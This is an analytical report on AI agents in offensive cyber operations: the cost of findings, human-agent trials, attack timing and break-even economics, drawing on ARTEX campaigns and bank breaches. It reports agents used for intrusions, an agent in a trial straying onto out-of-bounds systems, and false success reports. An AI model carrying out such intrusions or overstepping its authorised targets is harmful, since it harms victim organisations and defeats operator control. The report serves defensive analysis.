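The GPT-5 version was cheapest per finding and also the least reliable, since five of its 11 submissions were false. In one kind of error, it took a web server's ordinary response as proof that it had logged in when the login had failed. Somebody has to check for such mistakes. If that person also costs $60 an hour, the agent's advantage over the best professional disappears once checking takes about nine minutes per submission. (The calculation treats all findings as equally valuable, which they aren't.)

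Whether false findings matter more than cost depends on who is using the agent. A security team with hundreds of reports to read can lose more time on the false ones than the agent saves it in searching. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, about a trial of advanced models on government code, reports that filtering out low-confidence findings kept human reviewers focused, and that directing scarce staff time to the right findings matters more than the number of findings. An attacker may need only one true finding, though the operators of real campaigns have also lost time and money to false results.

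If one run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying will pay an average of *c*/*p* per success. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy every time, so each success cost the same as one run. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, needs more than three runs per success on average. That might still be cheap, but each failed run against a real company gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

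The $168 is a median, but an attacker who runs the agent many times would pay the average, which a few long runs could make higher. The figure also covers only the use of the model, not the labour of setting up the agent or acting on what it finds. Because Zero Energy had a single goal, a defender can't use the success rate to estimate how many false findings the same model would produce in an open-ended search.

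### Trials of people and agents together

An ideal trial would compare people alone, agents alone and people working with agents on the same task, with separate results for novices and experts. No published trial seems to have done all of this with current agents, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much an operator adds to an agent's performance.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled comparison of agents with and without people. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an agent, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Each participant then had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network. The researchers also had the agent work on the network by itself.

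People with the agent produced more valid findings and covered more of the network than people without it. More of them also got past the external-facing systems. On its own, the agent failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, so it seems to have needed human help. However, the best individual score came from someone working without AI.

Participants with the agent also tested many more out-of-bounds systems, which would break the terms of a professional's job. Attackers have no such terms, but the result suggests that a human operator can't be relied on to keep an agent to the intended target. Yu and colleagues found that which targets the agent treated as allowed could change during a test, partly in response to what people told it.

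Their comparison with the agent alone is less reliable than the one between the two groups of people, because it uses a single run with one model. Zero Energy shows that stronger models can get much further without help, at least with more time and a better starting position. Yu and colleagues also did not set out to measure whether novices gain more than experts.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half of the participants had access to AI models.

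AI access made little statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, and Aguirre and colleagues thought AI had given them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. The models' refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times.

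These participants were using 2025 models as chatbots, and RAND has since changed its assessment. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without cybersecurity expertise can now solve all the challenges that the trial's participants found hard, using agents available to anyone who can install Claude Code. The trial is therefore a bad guide to what a novice can do today. The new result does not show how much the novice contributes, because an agent might solve the same challenges without a person.

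In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles and prove it by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour student contest with 17 new puzzles. They gave 41 participants an AI assistant to chat with, and separately ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same puzzles. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, for $96.32 in model use.

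The agent's developers then returned to the five puzzles it had failed and gave it occasional guidance. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. In one case the agent had used up its budget trying to repair its own working environment before a person redirected it. The improvement fits what Lin and colleagues found with their hints. The new score isn't fairly comparable with those of the student teams, because the developers were experts in their own tool, had a second attempt and knew which puzzles needed their help.

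The students often did worse with their assistant than the agents did alone. Tang and colleagues blame vague instructions and missing context more than the model's reasoning. Experienced students gave the assistant better technical detail, while many novices kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. Still, some people with little security knowledge did well because they were good at using AI, so skill with agents may partly make up for a lack of hacking skill.

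A much larger contest had a similar result, but it is weaker evidence. Hack The Box, which sells security training, compared 120 teams that used agents under human oversight with 958 teams that did not. It reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with agents solved at least one, compared with 46% of the others. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the best teams with agents solved 27% of the challenges, and the best teams without them solved 16%. But the teams with agents were not a random sample, and more skilled or motivated teams may have been more likely to use them. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in how companies interpret the results.

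Agents did not help everyone in that contest. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that some of the weaker teams with agents were 12.5% slower because they got caught in unproductive loops and struggled to check the results. There is even less evidence about complete beginners. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agentic framework. The study is useful for seeing how a novice works, but it can't support a general estimate.

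The trials suggest that people help most when an agent is stuck or looking in the wrong place, and that recognising this takes some skill. People may well contribute less as agents get stuck less often. Their help could also shift to harder targets that neither people nor agents could manage alone. AISI thought that a person steering the agent might improve on the Zero Energy results, but did not test this.

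### Tests without defenders

In nearly all of these tests, nobody was trying to stop the attacker. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already noted that capture-the-flag tests represent defensive monitoring poorly, and described AISI's plans for more realistic networks with defensive tools. The Last Ones still had no defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had some defensive tools, but nobody to act on what they detected.

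Such a test is still useful to defenders because Zero Energy followed much of the standard advice on keeping intruders out, including tightly controlled administrator access, and two models got through it repeatedly. An organisation that relies on those measures alone, with nobody monitoring the network, has good reason to worry about an attacker who has a similar model and an initial foothold. Without waiting for a more realistic test, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

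A defender can't tell from the success rate whether a competent security team would have caught the models. An agent that sets off an alarm at every step gets the same score as one that sets off none if both reach the goal. A team might have responded to a single alert by isolating a machine and ending the attack, or might have dismissed it as a false alarm. To find out, testers would have to record the alerts the agent triggered and have people or software respond to them.

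Failure in such a test is easier to interpret. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through Zero Energy when nobody was defending it, it would presumably do no better against the same network with an alert security team. This inference applies only to an agent working alone with the same tools and budget, since a skilled operator might have got it past the point where it failed.

RAND points out that defenders may also be getting better with AI. If they are, a rise in attackers' scores on tests that measure only attack overstates the change in real risk. A test with active defenders would have to give them current AI tools and enough time to use them. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically had more than 15 uninterrupted hours.

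## How agents change the timing of an attack

GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 hours on Zero Energy would be slow for a criminal who wants money the same day, and fast for a spy who plans to stay for a year. Published figures on the speed of attacks measure at least four different intervals, or clocks:

- from the disclosure of a software flaw to its use in attacks
- from the first targeting of an organisation to privileged access, such as control of an administrator's account
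- from the first foothold to the next system (breakout time)
- from the beginning of a campaign to its end.

The four measures of timing can change independently. An intruder can take over an administrator's account within an hour and remain in the network for months. Some of the figures come from cases in which investigators saw an agent at work, while others are averages over all kinds of intrusion and may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

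### From a disclosed flaw to an attack

In the first half of 2026, attackers began using newly published exploits within 48 hours in 88% of the cases CrowdStrike counted, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). The 48 hours are measured from the publication of a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. The count presumably covers only exploits that attackers went on to use, so it doesn't mean that attackers use 88% of all published exploits.

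React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, shows how little time this leaves. It was disclosed on 3 December 2025, the same day the patches came out, and working exploit code appeared the next day. Two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. In the first four days, CrowdStrike's analysts followed up more than 800 leads at more than 80 victims. An organisation that installed patches once a week could easily have been too late.

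Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploitation from the release of the patch. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean for 2025 at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Kutscher concludes that exploitation before a patch is now routine. The mean alone can't establish that, because a few zero-days that attackers exploited for months before a patch would lower it a lot. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days.

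Neither figure separates attackers who used AI from those who didn't. The evidence that AI shortens this interval comes from individual cases. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first. Google also saw the North Korean group APT45 send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

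By November, Google was describing a more automated process. *Google*, an article for The Hill (Mancini, 2026), quotes the company's statement that attackers now use AI frameworks to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it, without human involvement. Attackers have long studied patches this way, but an agent can study every update. None of this work takes place on a victim's network, so defenders can't detect it while it is happening.

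### From targeting to privileged access

The best-known recent figure for the second clock comes from an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, the framework whose exposed consoles Check Point had examined. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes the FBI as saying that "some intrusions" went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Unlike the averages above, this figure is specifically about agents. But the FBI gives neither the number of these intrusions nor an average time, so the figure is evidence of how fast such an attack can be and doesn't establish a typical time.

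Three hours is quicker than the fastest run on Zero Energy, which took more than five. The most likely reason is that many real targets are easier. The FBI notes that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less security attention, such as supplier portals and old services, whereas AISI did not deliberately build a weak path into Zero Energy.

An easy target probably also explains some of the speed of an even faster attack. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* reports that on 28 November 2025 an attacker gained full administrative access to an Amazon cloud account in eight minutes. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026) also records the incident. The victim had left access keys in publicly readable storage, which Sysdig, the security company that investigated the case, calls "a huge mistake". The eight minutes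 are counted from initial access and exclude the search for a target. Investigators found strong evidence that the attacker had used language models to survey the account, write code and make decisions during the attack. They couldn't measure how long the same person would have needed without them.

Agents issue commands faster than a person who reads each result before acting. Vault Panda, one of the two groups that exploited React2Shell, used an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds, according to Adam Meyers, who heads intelligence at CrowdStrike (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Amazon recorded a slower agent on a decoy server. It took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that returned cloud credentials, then carried out 94 actions at an average of one every eight seconds (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an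 AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*).

However, the number of commands is a poor measure of progress, as was the number of messages in Check Point's cryptocurrency case. Amazon had designed its decoy to hand out fake credentials, so the agent met little resistance and gained nothing.

### Breakout time and hand-offs

The average breakout time in criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026). SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the average was a 65% improvement on the year before, and that in one intrusion data began to leave the network within four minutes of initial access. The 65% appears to refer to speed, which would mean that the average time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65) in 2024.

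The average breakout time leaves out espionage. It also leaves out intrusions that defenders stopped at the first machine, because those have no breakout to time. It therefore describes how fast successful criminals move, and defenders can't use it to work out how often intruders get past the first machine.

CrowdStrike's headline mentions the shorter breakout time alongside an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks. AI may well have shortened the breakout time, but the fact that both figures changed in the same year is weak evidence that it did, because an attacker with a valid password and a prepared script can reach a second machine in seconds without AI.

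Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes a much larger acceleration that AI does not explain. Some criminals specialise in gaining initial access and then pass it to another group, such as one that deploys ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report attributes the change to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to sell access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The second group then has everything it needs, though it may not start work immediately.

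Mandiant also concludes that, on the whole, AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025, because most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which describes developments in 2025 and concludes that AI has "fundamentally changed the speed and scale of attacks". The second report may be describing what the new tools make possible. The first report deserves more weight on what happened in 2025, since it is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

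The figures for 2026 will probably be different. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written jointly with Mandiant, warned of a new paradigm of "machine-speed intrusions". Meyers said in September that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 adversaries using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Mandiant's case data and CrowdStrike's breakout average both cover periods that ended before the ARTEX framework was released in August 2026. Nobody has yet published a comparable average for the months in which criminals adopted such frameworks.

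### Fast bursts inside long campaigns

Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an attacker is in a system before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. This was mostly because Mandiant handled more cases of long-running espionage and of North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired under false identities. Both types of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for 393 days on average.

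Dwell time is also an imperfect measure of campaign length because it stops at detection, and detection doesn't always mean defenders found the intruder. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. If agents helped extortionists send ransom notes sooner, dwell time would fall even if defenders had become no better at detection.

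*56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, by Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, reconstructs an intrusion from Amazon's cloud logs. The attacker used CyberStrikeAI, another agentic offensive framework. In one burst, 56 requests reached the cloud service in 141 milliseconds, an average of one every 2.5 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities (logins for people or programs) in four accounts.

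A language model could hardly have read each response and chosen the next request in 2.5 milliseconds. Even the quick agent in Amazon's decoy took well over a hundred times as long to choose one tool. The framework most likely sent a prepared batch of requests, as an ordinary script can. The burst was too fast for anyone to interrupt, but a defender who noticed it, or any of the attacker's other activity, might still have had days to remove the intruder.

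Google's main case from the second quarter of 2026 was a much shorter campaign. A criminal group with a suspected financial motive used several agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then assembled the framework there. The human operators supplied a prompt, a set of instructions for the agents and some prepared playbooks. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attackers used AI to plan, build and run the operation, and that scanning and troubleshooting needed little manual input.

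The six hours apparently include the planning and building but not the original break-in. The credentials belonged to third parties, so the campaign was broad, and the figure can't be compared with the time an attacker needs to work deep into one network. A conventional program could also have collected credentials quickly once somebody had written and debugged it, so the agents probably saved time mostly on the writing and debugging.

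Google did not consider this case fully autonomous. Riley notes that the company had not by then seen any fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Two months later, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Despite its title, the stage that Google said attackers had reached is one in which AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved, as Mancini explains. The length of an attack therefore still includes the time that operator takes.

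### How much automation can speed up an attack

Suppose that an attack done by hand takes one unit of time. An agent takes over a share *p* of that time and does the work *s* times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the whole attack is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used the argument in 1967 to show how the sequential part of a program limits the benefit of adding processors. The table gives the overall gain for a few values.

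| Share of time automated (*p*) | Agent 5 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Agent needs no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If an agent takes over 90 hours of an attack that used to need 100, and does that work in nine hours, the attack takes 19 hours and is 5.3 times as fast. Even an agent that needed no time at all would leave ten hours of human work, so automating 90% of the original hours can never make the attack more than ten times as fast. Beyond a certain point, an attacker gains much more speed by handing more human steps to the agent than by using a faster model. With an agent 100 times as fast as a person, going from 90% automation to 99% raises the overall speedup from about nine times to about 50 times.

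The law also implies that an attack can become *G* times as fast only if an agent takes over at least 1 − 1/*G* of the original time. The security company Sygnia investigated a lone attacker who used AI to break into a global organisation's cloud systems and attempt extortion. The intrusion took 72 hours, and ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) reports that one person would normally need several weeks. If "several" means three, the attack was seven times as fast, and the AI must have taken over at least 86% of the original time. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, also describes a "weeks-long" attack cut to 72 hours. The weeks are an estimate, though, because nobody timed the same attacker without AI.

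Anthropic's figure of 80–90% for GTG-1002 is not a suitable value for *p* in the formula, because it seems to be a share of the work, perhaps of the actions, and actions vary widely in how long they take. In a hypothetical attack with 1,000 actions, a person might need ten seconds for each of 900 routine commands (2.5 hours in total) and six minutes for each of 100 decisions (ten hours). An agent that takes over all the commands performs 90% of the actions, but those actions took only 20% of the original time. Even if the agent ran them instantly, the attack would be only 1.25 times as fast.

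Anthropic's published timings for GTG-1002 can't be used to calculate *p* either, because they were taken after automation. Calculating the gain would require knowing how long a person would have taken to do the agent's part. If a person would have taken ten times as long, an hour of agent work with ten minutes of review would replace ten hours and ten minutes, making that stage nearly nine times as fast. The review would hardly be a bottleneck if it really took ten minutes.

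Amdahl's law also assumes that automation creates no new work, but operators have to check agents' output for false findings. In the example with 90% automation and a tenfold faster agent, checking that takes 5% of the original time would reduce the overall speedup from 5.3 to 4.2. That may be why the operators in several of the cases above preferred to leave their agents unsupervised, even if it meant acting on mistakes.

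### The defender's race

To stop an attack before it reaches its goal, defenders have to do three things in less time than the attacker needs:

*T*(detection) + *T*(triage) + *T*(containment) < *T*(attack)

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real and how urgent it is, and it includes the time the alert waits for somebody to look at it. Suppose an attacker needs three hours. The defenders' software raises an alert after 20 minutes, the alert waits four hours in a queue, and the team then takes 30 minutes to isolate the affected machines. The response takes four hours and 50 minutes in total, so the attacker finishes almost two hours before the team does.

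Faster detection would barely help these defenders, because the response would still take four and a half hours even if the software raised the alert at once. Amdahl's law applies to the defence too, so even if detection and containment were both instant, the alert would still wait four hours in the queue. If detection and containment times stay the same, the alert has to leave the queue within two hours and ten minutes.

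Even this is optimistic, because the FBI's three hours begin with targeting, some of which happens outside the victim's network. If the attacker spends the first hour studying public information, defenders can't detect anything until only two hours remain. The alert can then wait no more than 70 minutes.

An older rule of thumb allowed one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to remedy it. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls this 1-10-60 rule obsolete because the total of 71 minutes is far longer than the average breakout time. A team that met the rule would usually fail to confine an intruder to the first machine. But it would still have time to stop an attacker who needed three hours to gain privileged access, even if the attacker was visible for only two of them. The rule is therefore still useful for preventing privileged access, though few teams with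 a four-hour queue come close to meeting it.

So a defender first has to decide which event the response must come before. Responding after the breakout means cleaning up more machines. Responding after the attacker gains privileged access is worse, because an administrator's account can undo many other defences, but there may still be time to stop the data from leaving. In the extreme cases CrowdStrike reports, with a breakout in 27 seconds or data leaving within four minutes, people would respond too late, as they did with Slammer. Only containment that starts automatically could be fast enough in such cases, though it also creates problems.

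A team that responds in 25 minutes on average is faster than the 29-minute average breakout, but it will still be too late whenever its response takes longer than that attacker's breakout. Breakout times evidently vary a lot, and so does the time alerts wait in queues.

Agents can shorten an attack and also lengthen the queue of alerts that defenders must handle. Greig reports that ARTEX makes many attempts, which set off defenders' sensors, but works too fast for defenders to keep up easily. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters now receive leads triggered by AI agents at 2.5 times the rate of leads triggered by people, though some of those agents may be legitimate software. Even a small excess of alerts can cause long delays. If a team can handle 10 alerts an hour and 12 arrive, 16 will be waiting after an eight-hour shift, and a new one will wait more than an hour and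 a half.

### Approvals, parallel work and nights

Each decision point delays the attack by the time the operator takes to decide plus the time the agent waits for the operator to turn up. GTG-1002's operators took minutes to approve a step, but they mostly worked from nine to six on weekdays, which is 45 of the 168 hours in a week. An agent that asked for approval just after six on a Tuesday would wait about 15 hours, and one that asked on a Friday evening would wait about 63. Either wait would be longer than the time the agent had saved in a stage of a few hours.

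These pauses can help defenders, particularly because GTG-1002's agents stopped before using stolen credentials on other machines. The wait falls within the breakout time, after the intruder has already done something that might have triggered an alert. The wait helps only if there was an alert and somebody acts on it. Meanwhile, the agent may do other work, such as searching the data it has already reached.

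An attacker who removes the approvals also removes the wait for them, which may save more time than the few minutes the operator spends on them. The attacker gives up some control in exchange. The criminal operators in the consoles Check Point described mostly accepted this, and the criminal group Google described had its agents troubleshoot without an operator. An espionage group that wants to stay in a network for 122 days has less to gain from saving a few hours.

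Parallel work can speed up a single attack, but only where the steps don't depend on one another. Several agents can examine different machines at once, as ARTEMIS did in the university test, but they can't use an administrator's password until one of them has found it. Adding agents therefore shortens the search, but dependent steps must still happen in order, which is the limit Amdahl originally described.

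An operator who uses agents can run several attacks at once, though each one takes as long as it would alone. If an attack needs three hours of agent work and 30 minutes of the operator's attention, one operator can keep seven going and, with good scheduling, finish one every half hour. Each victim still faces an attack that lasts three and a half hours. Simultaneous attacks matter more to a team that defends several of the victims, such as a company that monitors its customers' networks. Seven alarms would reach that team within a few hours, and the last ones would wait longest for a response. The FBI's alert says ARTEX makes simultaneous operations against multiple targets possible.

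Agents can also work while both attackers and defenders are asleep. In the statement Mancini quotes, Google asks readers to imagine a hacker who "doesn't eat, sleep, or get tired". Human attackers could always choose a quiet night or work in shifts, but attacking outside working hours matters more when the attack is short. When an intrusion took two weeks, a team that was away from Friday evening to Monday morning lost about a fifth of the time it had to respond. If an agent starts a three-hour attack at seven on Friday evening, the same team first sees the alert on Monday morning, 59 hours after the attack ends. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, predicts that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

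## Cost, skill and the number of targets

An operator who can run seven attacks at once needs a steady supply of organisations worth attacking. Before agents, most organisations were not worth a tailored attack because skilled people's time cost too much to spend on every target, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010).

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that an attacker who knows the name of a customer's dog can occasionally get into that customer's bank account, but that learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Agents make this kind of work cheaper because they can learn something specific about each target and act on it without taking up much of a person's time.

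### When an attack pays

An attack pays on average when

*p* × *G* > *h* × *w* + *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from a success, *h* is the number of hours the operator spends on the target, *w* is what an hour of that person's time is worth, and *c* is the cost of computing. Dividing the right-hand side by *p* gives the smallest gain that makes the attack worthwhile. The table works this out for an invented attack, with the operator's time at $100 an hour.

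| Invented attack | Operator's time | Computing | Chance of success | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 hours | $0 | 5% | $80,000 |
| With an agent | 1 hour | $100 | 2% | $10,000 |
| With an agent that needs a lot of checking | 10 hours | $100 | 2% | $55,000 |
| With an agent on stolen model access | 1 hour | $0 | 2% | $5,000 |

By hand, the attack costs $4,000 and succeeds once in 20 attempts, so each success has to bring in $80,000 to break even. With an agent, it costs $200 and succeeds once in 50 attempts, so each success has to bring in only $10,000. The agent's success rate would have to fall to one in 400 before the attacker needed $80,000 again. The operator's time matters more than the success rate, because ten hours of checking would remove most of the agent's advantage.

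In this example, an organisation that would yield $30,000 is worth attacking with the agent but was not worth attacking manually. The number of such organisations depends on how value is distributed. Herley's paper relies on power laws, in which a few targets are worth a great deal and most are worth little. In one simple power law, halving the sum doubles the number of targets worth at least that much. Going from $80,000 to $10,000 halves the sum three times, so eight times as many organisations are worth attacking. The true distribution may well be different. The gain also depends on what an attacker can extract, which for a small clinic with patient records could be more than its size suggests.

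The attacker can also be less selective. In the earlier example of Herley's argument, one attack in 20 had to succeed, so the attacker needed a visible trait 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. Here each attack costs a twentieth as much, so one success in 400 is enough, and the trait need only be 25 times as common.

In a 40-hour week, the operator can attack one organisation by hand or 40 with agents. Over 20 weeks, that means an average of one victim by hand or 16 with agents. The operator has an average of only one hour per target when using agents, but most targets need no attention, which leaves more time to steer the intrusions that do. For example, if agents try 100 organisations and find openings at ten, the operator can spend ten hours on each of those ten and still average one hour per target.

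But successful attacks create more work, because somebody has to read the stolen data and negotiate with the victim or find a buyer. The rule only works if *G* is what remains after subtracting the cost of that work. An operator with four victims every five weeks could run out of time to extort them long before running out of targets.

The rule also leaves out the cost of building the attack software, which took more human work than any other part of the GTG-1002 campaign. Only a large or well-funded campaign could justify that expense. Anthropic points out that anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of this software, and *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes such tools as widely available.

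Careful manual work is still worthwhile against some targets. Against a single target worth $1 million, the manual attack in the table returns $46,000 on average after costs, compared with $19,800 for the attack with an agent. An attacker with only one such target would still do better to assign a person to it, probably with an agent's help.

The table's $100 for computing is invented, but it falls between two real figures. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity agency, in which ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and managing software code. The attack took 35 minutes and cost €2. A median run against AISI's much better protected Zero Energy network cost $168. Neither figure includes the operator's time, and a real attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts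 on other targets.

### The ARTEX campaigns

The most extensive evidence of cheap attacks on many targets comes from ARTEX. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after attackers had misused it, but copies stayed in circulation. The security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the public internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

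The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server counts twice. The count also includes many consoles that belong to researchers and authorised testers, and it misses any hidden behind a firewall. Nobody can work out the number of attackers from this count. Still, double counting can't explain a roughly hundredfold rise in new consoles, and about 4,200 were online in the last week.

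Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the November alert in which the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations around the world. The targets were in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and several other sectors. Greig reports that ARTEX's users include both criminals and states.

Besides supplier portals and old services, the alert lists employee applications, sales-support systems and the servers behind mobile apps as systems that ARTEX is good at finding. Lower effort per target also matters inside a large organisation. A bank was always worth attacking, but an intruder working by hand might not have spent a week testing one of its sales tools. If an agent can test all of them for a few dollars each, the bank's least important system needs about as much protection as its website.

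In South Korea, attackers hit seven financial firms, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, in the five days from 1 October and exposed information on more than 67,000 people, according to Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. The FBI also puts the number at about 67,000 and describes the attacks as financially motivated.

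The attacks and the data exposure are better established than who carried them out and how. The finding that the attacker used ARTEX comes from CrowdStrike, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The FBI also names ARTEX, but its alert draws on published research and may not be independent confirmation. Attacks on seven firms in five days would be a striking example of one person's reach, if one person was responsible. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 8 October the police were still examining whether the attacker was an individual or a group, and that CrowdStrike could not confirm its link to a possible suspect.

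CrowdStrike attributed the breaches to poor security as well as AI, a view summarised in the headline of Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. That fits the break-even rule, because weak security raises *p* and an agent lowers the cost of finding out where security is weak.

### ConnectWise and the European Commission

The ConnectWise case had many more targets. ConnectWise sells software for managing other organisations' IT, including a service that backs up their Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) reports that the group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations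 since September.

An AI agent can evidently waste effort on a very large scale. Just before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 tried to guess its way into 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins over four days, and the campaign failed. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, nearly 98% of the activity produced lockout responses, so the group was presumably mostly retrying accounts that were already blocked.

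The group then used stolen credentials from ConnectWise's backup service to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. Customers had already allowed the service into their Microsoft 365 systems. Microsoft has confirmed further activity in several of the environments, including changes that would let the intruders return. It did not say how many customers the group had compromised, and it cautioned that a successful login does not necessarily mean data was stolen.

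It is also unclear how much of this reach came from AI. Guessing passwords has long been a scalable attack in Herley's sense. Trying one supplier's credentials on all of its customers is too, and an ordinary script can do both. The agents' work after logging in is better evidence of a change, because each customer has different accounts and permissions that an intruder has to examine separately. Microsoft reported that most of the group's targeting failed, but that it gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations" in a short time. If people had done the work after login by hand, the group would probably have had to limit itself to a few customers.

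Less is known about the attack on the European Commission. On 19 November a spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool and that the Commission had detected the first signs on 22 October (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution and notified the people affected. The spokesperson said the investigation was still open, but investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

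The Commission did not name the tool, but POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX. POLITICO also reported that the attack had disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Some of that disruption may have come from the Commission's own decision to take services offline, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of what the attackers did.

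These cases all fit the break-even rule only in part. The rule predicts the largest change for little-known organisations, but banks and the European Commission have always attracted attackers. Attacks on smaller organisations seldom make international news, so it is hard to tell from the published cases whether such attacks have multiplied. Some of ConnectWise's customers are probably small and little known, but Microsoft has not described them individually.

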